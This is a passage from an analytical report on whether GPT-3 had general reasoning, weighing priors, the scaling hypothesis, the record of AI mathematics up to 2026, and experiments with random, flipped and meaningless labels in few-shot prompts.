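But usefulness can be indirect evidence of difficulty. People work hardest on what is valuable, so a valuable ability that nobody has managed to build is probably harder than most. By 2020 researchers had been trying to build general reasoning for over sixty years. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared its present state with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once a person had described them in its terms,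 but it never got far beyond puzzles. Neural networks had long been disappointing too. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought that nearly 25 years of work on such networks had brought reasoning no closer to being solved, and that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was a sign that researchers should consider other approaches.

How much these failures should lower the prior depends on how closely the old attempts resembled GPT-3. None of them used nearly as much computing power or training text. If a method works only above a certain scale, failures below that scale are weak evidence against it.

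### Is chess the right comparison?

The reader's argument relies heavily on the choice of comparison class. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts, gives

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With two successes in two attempts, the rule gives a probability of 3/4. Suppose we instead compare GPT-3 with ten earlier projects that aimed at general reasoning, all of which failed. (The number ten is invented.) The rule then gives 1/12, or about 8%. The rule doesn't determine which comparison class to use.

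All four members of the reader's class are narrow, which is a serious weakness. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Chess turned out to be easier than people had expected because it didn't require general reasoning. This is a reason to expect narrow solutions to impressive tasks, whereas the reader needs a reason to expect general ones. One participant in the 2020 discussions also compared GPT-3 to Deep Blue, treating GPT-3's command of language as weaker evidence of the same kind, namely success at a task that people had wrongly thought would require general intelligence.

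If a general reasoner could learn any of these skills to a high level, then general reasoning must be at least as hard to develop as the hardest of them, since a system that had it could learn that skill too. The reader could avoid this conclusion by setting a low standard for general reasoning, and did expect GPT-3 to reason no better than a fifth-grader, who can learn the rules of chess without being able to beat Deep Blue. But even at this level, the ability has to extend to unfamiliar tasks, and nothing in the comparison class tests that.

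### Moravec's paradox

How hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard the ability is to develop. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that natural selection has made them so good at it that they do it without effort. Abstract thought, on his account, is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because we are still bad at it.

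Moravec's paradox supports the suspicion that people overrate the difficulty of reasoning. It shows that formal tasks can be easy for machines, but a narrow skill is enough for most of these tasks. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were checkers and test questions, for which programmers could write special procedures. Programs of that time could not produce advice about a leaking roof. The paradox is therefore weak evidence that general reasoning is easier to develop than vision.

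### What evolution can tell us

Moravec also drew more direct encouragement from evolution. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and he thought animal intelligence likewise showed that machine intelligence was possible. If blind natural selection could produce human intelligence, the argument goes, it can't be extremely hard for engineers to produce something similar.

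Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, examine a flaw in this argument. They compare two possibilities. On one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. On the other, the path is so difficult that only one such planet in 10^1000 gets there. Any civilization that evolves will find that its own planet succeeded, whichever possibility is true. So

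P(we find that intelligence evolved here | easy) = P(we find that intelligence evolved here | hard) = 1,

and the likelihood ratio is 1. On this way of reckoning, the bare fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. This is an observation selection effect: the evidence could only ever have come from a planet where evolution succeeded.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. This strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to settling the question almost without looking at the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. This does not automatically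 favor that hypothesis, so the details of evolutionary history matter more, such as when each step occurred and whether it occurred more than once.

The last common ancestor of octopuses, crows and elephants was something like a flatworm, so a good deal of intelligence evolved several times. Shulman lists three possible explanations in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee and ours. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, and we observe its descendants because only a planet with such an ancestor would produce observers. The second possibility complicates this report's question, because general reasoning is a natural candidate for the hard step.

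General reasoning is very useful, and only one species has much of it, but its rarity is weak evidence that it is hard to produce. Shulman and Bostrom give reasons why selection may not favor intelligence even where it helps. Brains use a lot of energy, clever animals mature slowly, and an animal that is likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, at least if we reject the self-indication assumption, but rules out many particular ways it could be hard. They think the argument from evolution should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible. But something feasible could still take a century to develop, so their conclusion is little help in setting a prior for whether GPT-3 has a general reasoning ability.

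They estimated evolution's resources by calculating that a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or roughly 10^38 to 10^51 in all, to simulate the nervous systems of a billion years of animals within a year. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, at least a million billion times less. They expected engineers to avoid much of evolution's waste, but could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 also had a library of human writing to learn from, a large advantage that no animal had at the start. A commenter in 2020 pointed out that language is hard to evolve because speakers are of no use without listeners, and vice versa. A network trained on text doesn't face that problem.

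### Many tools or a few deep principles

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Much of the debate depended on what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly a large stock of tools and knowledge, which people and machines accumulate piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought it came mostly from a few deep principles. He pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours and whose ancestors parted from ours only a few million years ago. Evolution had little time to add many complicated new parts, yet humans became able to travel to the moon. Hanson attributed the difference mostly to culture, since humans can copy and build on one another's discoveries.

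If Hanson is right, we should start by assuming that a single training run is unlikely to produce general reasoning, and expect a model to have many skills of uneven quality. Yudkowsky's view makes a sudden gain in generality more plausible, though it doesn't imply that predicting text is the way to get one.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed over AlphaGo Zero, a program that used one fairly simple network and taught itself to play Go better than any human. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that a powerful tool for board games doesn't show how many more such tools a general intelligence would need.

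GPT-3 is hard to count as evidence for either side of the debate, because the participants conflated the number of ideas a network's designers need with the number of abilities the trained network has. GPT-3's designers needed few ideas, since it is a stack of similar layers trained to predict text. The trained network could still have a very large number of abilities. Natural selection is also a simple process, and it produced the liver, the eye and the immune system. So the simplicity of the method is no evidence that it produced one general ability rather than many separate ones.

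### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) contains the best-known argument that a short recipe would be enough to produce general reasoning. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once we have a suitable type of network, we need only train larger and larger versions on more data, and increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

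Why should predicting text require reasoning at all? Branwen's answer uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. In bits per character, the loss on a text of n characters is

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(character t | all earlier characters).

A model that guesses at random among the 256 possible values of a byte has a loss of 8. Branwen describes roughly how the loss falls as a model learns:

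| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3 to 4 | Words, punctuation and plurals |
| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Human-level prediction |

The later gains are tiny. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would reduce its loss by less than 0.02 bits compared with a model that guessed. Remembering whether a character is alive or dead would reduce it by far less. According to Branwen, the gap between the best models and human performance consists of everything the models still get wrong, including causes, logic and people's intentions, so a model that closed the gap would have to understand these things.

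Branwen also suggests how training could lead from memorization to reasoning. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for addition. But with enough different sums in the training text, memorizing them takes more space than the procedure, and training favors the procedure. Similarly, if the text contains enough slightly different procedures, the most compact solution could be a general way of learning them. Description length involves the same trade-off between separate skills and a general ability. Branwen thought GPT-3 had reached the point of having a general way of learning procedures, while GPT-2 had been too small or too briefly trained.

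This account of GPT-3 is possible, but Branwen had no measurement showing that the second step took place. Branwen also admitted having long found the thesis unconvincing, because many methods produce intelligence in principle with unlimited resources. This method might have needed more text than exists or models a hundred orders of magnitude larger, or it might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's performance changed Branwen's mind.

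### nostalgebraist's reply in 2021

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist accepted most of this, agreeing that the loss would keep falling as models grew, that it might reach the limit set by the randomness of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities. Such a predictor would have to be able to write a textbook of advanced geometry or improvise a debate among leading economists, because such texts occur. But nostalgebraist disagreed about how quickly models would improve. Someone will soon pay for ten times the computing power if that is enough for noticeably better reasoning, but nobody will ever pay for 10^100 times as much.

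Branwen and nostalgebraist both relied on the fact that reasoning contributes very little to the loss. Branwen concluded that a model would eventually have to reason for its loss to keep falling, while nostalgebraist concluded that the abilities people care about could depend on a final small reduction in loss that no feasible model could achieve.

The argument that general reasoning would develop quickly rested mainly on the claim that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2. Branwen estimated that loss fell by about half between the two models, from 3.3 to 1.73. But the first figure is in bits and the second seems to be in nats, which are about 1.44 times as large, so the real fall was probably closer to a quarter. In the formula Branwen used for GPT-3's loss, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.048, so a further thousandfold increase in computing power would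 reduce loss by about 28%. Branwen answered "I don't know" when asked, in an imaginary dialogue, what abilities such a reduction would bring.

nostalgebraist expected it to bring few new ones. The standard loss penalizes a model most for what it predicts worst, so each increase in size goes disproportionately to its weakest areas. As a result, a model becomes passable at almost everything while it is still small, and larger models mainly do the same things more reliably. OpenAI researchers had reported, for example, that small models answered "George Washington" when asked for any early president. nostalgebraist instead gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, and found the right name among the smaller models' top ten guesses even where it was not their first. The knowledge was there in a faint form, and size made it clearer.

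From this, nostalgebraist predicted that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with text, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would produce more convincing imitations of abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. When writing the draft, nostalgebraist knew of only one sudden gain, GPT-3's arithmetic. On publishing it in November 2021, the blogger added a note acknowledging others, from early results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

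One reader replied that reliability might be exactly what reasoning lacks. If a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving the problem is p^50:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 steps right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that improves gradually at single steps can go from failing at the whole problem to solving it reliably. nostalgebraist agreed that this could happen where the accuracy per step was in the right range, and thought it might explain the jump in arithmetic. I think it also undermines the prediction, because a model that becomes "only more reliable" can go from never finishing a proof to usually finishing it.

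### The record since 2020

Two years later, Branwen judged in a follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the hypothesis had held up. The results of 2026 are much better evidence of how hard it was to reach strong reasoning. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Todd had given a result like this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

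On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. Alpöge wrote in his posted account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Associated Press, 2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that humans and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (Hindustan Times,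 2026).

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%, but on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, they expected 62% and the best score was 82%. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect on total employment and output so far. The researchers went furthest wrong on distant forecasts, such as those for 2054, which depend on some idea of how hard the problem is, whereas a forecast for the next twelve months can largely extend the current trend.

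The reader of 2020 was right that people overrated the difficulty of reasoning, at least in mathematics. Branwen's expectations were also largely right. nostalgebraist's prediction that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning was wrong about today's models.

The prediction was less clearly wrong about scale. nostalgebraist was writing about larger versions of GPT-3, and the strongest later models were also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes the kinds of output that succeed more likely. They also write long working before they answer. This lets them try an argument, find a mistake and start again, whereas GPT-3 had to answer each sum immediately. In 2021 nostalgebraist had named this ability as something GPT lacked, writing that people generate an argument and then criticize it, while GPT could not take back what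 it had already written. The blogger doubted that a network of this type would develop such a procedure internally and thought that a larger system around it might have to supply one.

Branwen can also claim some credit here for describing text prediction as a big part of the way to AGI but not the whole of it, and for imagining large pretrained networks inside systems that learn by reinforcement. The record therefore supports Branwen's broad program more clearly than it supports the claim that size alone is enough.

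### What the record implies about GPT-3

Later success can properly affect our prior for GPT-3, even though it came afterwards, because the proofs of 2026 are evidence about difficulty that is separate from the few-shot scores. But they can raise the prior only so far. Let R be the hypothesis that strong reasoning was within several years' reach of models like GPT-3, and G the hypothesis that GPT-3 itself had a general reasoning ability. Then

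P(G) = P(G | R) P(R) + P(G | not R) P(not R).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 2020 someone gave R a probability of 30%, and G a probability of 20% if R was true and 2% if it was false. Their prior for G was then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, or about 7%. If events since then make R certain, the probability of G rises to 20%, and further evidence for R can't raise it any more. With the likelihood ratio of 1.6 from the shared-cause version of the Bayesian example, the few-shot successes would then raise it to about 29%, compared with 11% if the person had started from the 2020 prior. That is a substantial change, but general reasoning is still less likely than not.

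The answer depends on P(G | R), and the record provides little evidence about it. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out an ability that pretraining has already created, GPT-3 may have had some of that ability in 2020. If reinforcement learning creates much of the ability, or if pretraining creates it only in far larger models, GPT-3 could have had none, and the later history would look the same.

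We also can't tell from the record whether the models of 2026 have one capacity or many. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis rules out the simplest form of memorization, because there was no earlier proof to memorize. But a system could have found it with many mathematical skills, an effective way of combining them and a program that rejected every faulty step. Mathematics suits such a system unusually well, since it offers a vast supply of practice problems and answers that a computer can check. Most of the unfamiliar tasks that a general reasoner should be able to handle offer neither.

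## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

Examples can help a model either recognize a task it already knows or learn a new one, and a few-shot score doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers have therefore altered the examples to find out which parts matter. Putting wrong answers in the examples should make the score much lower if the model is learning the task, but only slightly lower if it just needs to recognize the task and the task is still obvious.

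### Recognition as an average over known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal account of task recognition. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what sort of document the text comes from, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

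If the model knows a finite list of tasks, its prediction is

p(y | prompt) = Σ_t p(y | t, prompt) × p(t | prompt).

Here y is a possible answer and t is one of the known tasks. Given the prompt, p(y | t, prompt) is the probability of that answer if t is the task, and p(t | prompt) is the probability that t is the task. Σ_t adds up the products for all the known tasks. (Xie and colleagues use an integral, which also covers a continuous range of tasks.) By Bayes' rule, p(t | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | t) × p(t), where p(t) reflects how common the task was in the training text.

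Suppose a model knows only two ways to continue "Marie Curie was", by nationality or by occupation, and that occupations are four times as common. Suppose also that each example giving a nationality is ten times as probable under the nationality task. The model gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 if the task is nationality and 0.05 if it is occupation. With no examples, the probability of "Polish" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. One example changes the odds on nationality from 1 to 4 into 10 to 4, and each further example multiplies them by ten again:

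| Examples | Probability that the task is nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

The examples raise the probability of the right answer about Marie Curie toward 0.9, and most of the increase comes from the first example. They add no information about her, and the 0.9 reflects how well the model had already learned the answer. GPT-3's results on two-digit sums followed the same pattern, so a system with only narrow skills could improve considerably when given examples.

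Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a predictor becomes as accurate as possible if the tasks differ enough to tell apart. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a related result about how many examples are enough, and concluded that in-context learning of this kind is more about identifying a task than learning it. But both proofs assume that the task in the prompt was among those in pretraining, and people dispute whether this is true for GPT-3. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five tasks, and in-context learning failed on five new ones. This fits the theory, though training on only five tasks gives a network little opportunity to acquire a way of learning others.

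The account also allows for more learning than it first appears to. A statistician who fits a straight line to data by Bayesian methods is choosing from a family of known possibilities, the set of all straight lines, and this is normally called learning. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers, the type of network GPT-3 is, behaved like a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their training. So the breadth of the family of "known tasks" matters a great deal, and nobody knows how broad it is for GPT-3.

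Researchers also disagree about whether language models follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. The property requires the current prediction to equal the average of the predictions one expects to make after the next example. A forecaster who says 60% now but expects to say 70% on average after one more observation should already be saying 70%. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that models adapt to changed labels in a way consistent with Bayesian updating. The task-recognition explanation doesn't depend on which paper is right, since a model could weigh possible tasks roughly as Bayes' rule describes without following it exactly.

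### Random labels

In the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested language models on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. They gave the models 16 examples with correct labels, 16 examples with labels drawn at random, or no examples. They used six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, though they could afford to run GPT-3 on only six of the sets.

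Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still scored much higher with randomly labeled examples than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the reviews with unrelated sentences, most setups lost between 3 and 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the examples didn't pair a question with an answer, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. The examples apparently showed the models which answers were possible, what sort of text would come up and how to lay out a reply. Scores rose little after the first eight examples, whether the labels were right or random, so nostalgebraist was right, for tasks like these,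 to doubt that a fiftieth example adds much.

The Bayesian account can explain why random labels lower accuracy so little. In a simple case, the model must infer whether the task is ordinary sentiment classification or a reversed version in which "positive" means bad. Each correct label favors the ordinary task, and each wrong one favors the reversed task by the same factor. When about half the labels are wrong, they roughly cancel out, and the result depends on the prior. The prior favors the ordinary task because the ordinary meaning of "positive" is much more common in text.

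Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, but allowed that the models learned in a looser sense by adapting to the format and the possible answers. The strict conclusion applies only to the tasks they tested. The models could probably tell good reviews from bad before they saw the prompt. Similarly, a person who can add will ignore a few misprints in a page of worked sums, but that doesn't show that the person can't learn from worked examples. Nobody had shown that GPT-3 would ignore the answers in a task like word scrambling, which it could hardly do without examples.

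Some losses were also larger than the small average. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases when the labels were random. It lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels consistently, so that every good review in the prompt was "negative" and every bad one "positive". This gave the model another rule to follow, which random labels don't. They scored the model's answers by the labels' ordinary meanings, so a model would keep its usual score if it ignored the flipped labels and fall well below the 50% expected from guessing if it adopted the new rule.

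With 16 examples of each label, flipping the labels cut the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a successor of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for PaLM, a Google model, but only to about chance for GPT-3. The labels therefore affected GPT-3's answers, but not enough to make it follow the reversed rule.

This result is poor by the Bayesian standard. Suppose the prior odds on the reversed task are only one in a million, and each flipped example is nine times as probable under it as under the ordinary task. After seven examples, the odds are 9⁷ / 1,000,000, or nearly 5 to 1 in favor of the reversed task. GPT-3 had 32 examples, so it either treated the reversed task as almost impossible or gave the labels far less weight than it should have. It is hard to dismiss all 32 labels as mistakes, even though a sensible reader may take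 strange labels for mistakes. Of the label experiments, this one provides the most direct evidence against general reasoning in GPT-3.

In their second design, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning for the model to overcome. Accuracy fell only slightly for the largest models but much more for the small ones. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion. On easier tasks, such as judging sentiment, even small models often did better than chance.

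Training PaLM models to follow instructions made them better at learning new labels but worse at giving up the labels' usual meanings. After this training, the smallest model scored 9.6 points higher with meaningless labels. With flipped labels, none of the trained models fell below chance, as they would have if they had followed them.

Using both designs separates recognizing a task from learning one. With random labels, the model can rely only on recognition, whereas with meaningless labels it has to learn which label goes with which inputs. Pan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) builds on it and reserves the phrase "true" in-context learning for success on a task that pretraining did not include.

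Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, challenged the idea that labels hardly matter. They found that flipped labels usually made the open models LLaMA and Falcon perform significantly worse. They also measured the probabilities behind the answers, which can reveal effects that accuracy doesn't. If a model's confidence in the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it still gives the right answer, but the examples have affected it. Even so, as their title indicates, they do not regard in-context learning as ordinary learning from data.

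The finding about model size has held up least well. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models with only 3 to 4 billion weights, about a fiftieth of GPT-3's number. Given a dozen sentences labeled "foo" or "bar", these models label a new sentence correctly. Learning an arbitrary label evidently doesn't require a very large model, and the size thresholds reported in 2023 probably had as much to do with how people trained models then as with size. The shuffled-label test has since become a control. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) runs each test twice, with correct and with shuffled pairs, to check that any gains go beyond the effects Min and colleagues found.

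So language models can learn something from a prompt that they could not have known before, but very little. If a model can already tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, there are only two ways to assign the labels "foo" and "bar" to them, so learning the right one takes one bit of information. The model may also have to find out which distinction the prompt's writer has in mind. With a thousand familiar distinctions to choose from, there are 2,000 possibilities, and identifying the right one takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. A general reasoner would have to work out rules that are not among the distinctions it already knows.

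### Instructions in place of examples

If examples only identify a task, a clear enough description should be able to replace them, as Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued in 2021 in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Min and colleagues summarize their view as saying that examples help the model locate a task it learned in pretraining, and are therefore unnecessary. Min and colleagues agreed that examples help the model locate the task, but thought they were usually the easiest and least ambiguous way to do it.

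The blogger janus took the argument further in "Language models are 0-shot interpreters", which nostalgebraist discusses. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 translated French much better with examples than without. When janus tried to replicate this, many of the zero-shot failures were cases where the model had printed a blank line or repeated the French instead of translating it. When it did try to translate, it seemed to do about as well as with examples.

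The usual measure of translation quality averages over all the sentences, so it doesn't show whether a model translates badly or often fails to attempt a translation. If a model attempts only half the sentences and each attempt scores 0.4, the average is 0.2. A model that attempts every sentence and translates them all badly could get the same average. In the first case, examples can double the average by getting the model to attempt every sentence, without improving its French.

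janus also found that a single example could be worse than none. The model sometimes treated the content of the example as relevant to the next sentence, as if both came from one passage. With several examples, it was clearer that they were separate items. Once a prompt made the task clear, further examples brought no improvement.

A later test by janus had GPT-3 sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28% right from a description in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples when the prompt looked like documentation for Python code. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have been able to sort much better than its few-shot score suggested. A familiar format brought out this ability better than ten correct examples did. This is odd for a general reasoner, which should be able to apply the same rule however the request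 is worded. nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no real sorting procedure and was in effect averaging over the many programming tutorials in its training text. janus concluded only that it is misleading to think of GPT-3 as learning tasks like translation from the prompt, not that it learns nothing from prompts.

Instructions alone are not always enough for a model to solve a problem. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026), a model attempted nine problems with the help of algebra software. It solved five when the prompt contained ten worked examples. An abstract description of the method led to the fewest successes and the most back-and-forth. Nine problems are too few to establish much, but worked examples can evidently convey steps that a summary leaves out. The model may still be using these steps to combine skills it already has.

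### Guessing the task and doing it

janus's translation results illustrate the two parts of a few-shot score that nostalgebraist distinguished in 2021, guessing the task and doing it. If a model scores nothing when it guesses wrong, then

score = r × a,

where r is the probability that it attempts the intended task and a is its accuracy when it does. Take a small model with r = 0.50 and a = 0.80, and a large one with r = 0.95 and a = 0.84. (The numbers are invented.) The small model scores 0.40 and the large one 0.80. Someone looking only at the scores would say that the larger model is twice as good at the task, when it is 5% better at the task and nearly twice as good at guessing what the task is.

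OpenAI had emphasized that larger models gain more from examples. But according to janus, larger models also gain more from a task description with no examples, and that description accounts for a larger share of their final performance. nostalgebraist compared OpenAI's emphasis to praising a friend's hearing because she always catches what you say the second time if she misses it the first, which may be true but is an odd way to show that she hears well.

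nostalgebraist preferred tests that leave no doubt about what the model is supposed to do. An experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end of it. For a language model, the equivalent is to train it briefly on the task, so that the training itself rewards the right behavior. By this standard GPT-3 looked less remarkable. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, it did about as well with examples in its prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after training of this kind. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores showed, nostalgebraist wrote, or the extra size had bought very little. The blogger later acknowledged a 2021 method that brought GPT-type models level with BERT models of similar size by tuning the prompt itself.

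Brief training may teach the model the task instead of showing whether it could already do it. BERT-Large also often saw more examples than GPT-3. nostalgebraist thought neither problem was serious, because training often needs to adjust only a tiny fraction of a model's weights, and 10 to 100 examples can be enough for BERT.

The confound is less of a problem for GPT-3's few-shot arithmetic than for its translation. With 50 solved sums in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model very likely identified the task as addition, so its much lower score than GPT-3's on two-digit problems looks like a real difference in ability. GPT-3's own gain from the first example is much easier to explain by task recognition.

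### Rules that the model has to find in the prompt

More recent experiments use artificial material, so that prior knowledge of language helps the model less. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks with material such as strings of symbols and mazes, using up to 100 examples per prompt and collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model. Because de Wynter mislabeled 5% of the items to catch memorization, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score about 95%.

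For four of the tasks, the table gives the models' average accuracy with the best prompt, next to the best of several simple learning programs:

| Question | Language models | Simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain a fixed pattern? | 94% | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these operations on a list give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Is the second string the first one reversed? | 61% | 72% |

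The comparison is unfair to the language models in one way, because the simple programs learned from 2,000 examples. But the models nearly mastered one question and did little better than guessing on another, even though all four have yes-or-no answers and short rules. Reversal, the rule GPT-3 failed on, was again among the hardest.

The examples mattered. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but, with enough examples, came close to its level with sensible instructions. The examples made up for the missing description, which is the reverse of what Reynolds and McDonell had proposed. On average, the models did best with 50 to 100 examples. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements into two kinds. Four of them, including GPT-4o, peaked at roughly 5 to 20 examples and then got slightly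 worse. The difference between the studies would make sense if sorting ordinary sentences mainly requires recognition and artificial strings require more learning, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

By De Wynter's standard, a learner has mastered a task only if its errors stay rare when the test items come from a different distribution than the examples, such as larger mazes. The models' accuracy fell as the test items grew less like the examples, and it fell most when the prompt had them write out steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that it relies on regularities in the prompt and is not robust. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) reaches a similar middle position, that in-context learning goes beyond memorization but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. Neither result is what one would expect from a strong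 general reasoning ability. However, De Wynter did not test reasoning models, and expected them to do better but still be brittle and inconsistent.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on prompts generated from an invented map. The researchers assign unrelated words to the cells of a grid, or to points along a line, and then produce a long sequence of words by moving at random between neighboring positions. The prompt doesn't describe the map, so the model can infer it only from which words tend to follow which.

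In four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the internal representations of the words gradually came to match the map, with neighbors on the map getting more similar representations. The models could also continue the sequence with a valid next word. But they did poorly when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though they represented the map just as well.

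In a harder task, the model saw up to ten examples of a rule such as "go from each word to the word two cells below it" and had to apply the rule to another word. The open models' best results were around 40%, on the smaller grid. When the researchers spelled out the position of every word, some of the models scored above 75%. So these models could often work out the rule but could not apply it to a map they had only inferred.

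The study tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. They did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids, even though they could write out long reasoning before answering. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect once the prompt gave the positions, so finding the rule was not the obstacle for them either. In a separate test, they could usually tell that a sequence came from a grid and give the grid's size, which is much easier than working out where each word belongs.

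These failures are evidence that reasoning models did not have a fully general ability to learn from a prompt. The map task requires a model to build an unfamiliar structure from examples and then use it for something else, which is closer to general reasoning than attaching "foo" to good reviews. But all four reasoning models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. These maps could not have been in any model's training text, so recognizing a familiar task can't fully explain the partial successes, in which GPT-5 or Gemini followed a two-step rule along a line of arbitrary words.

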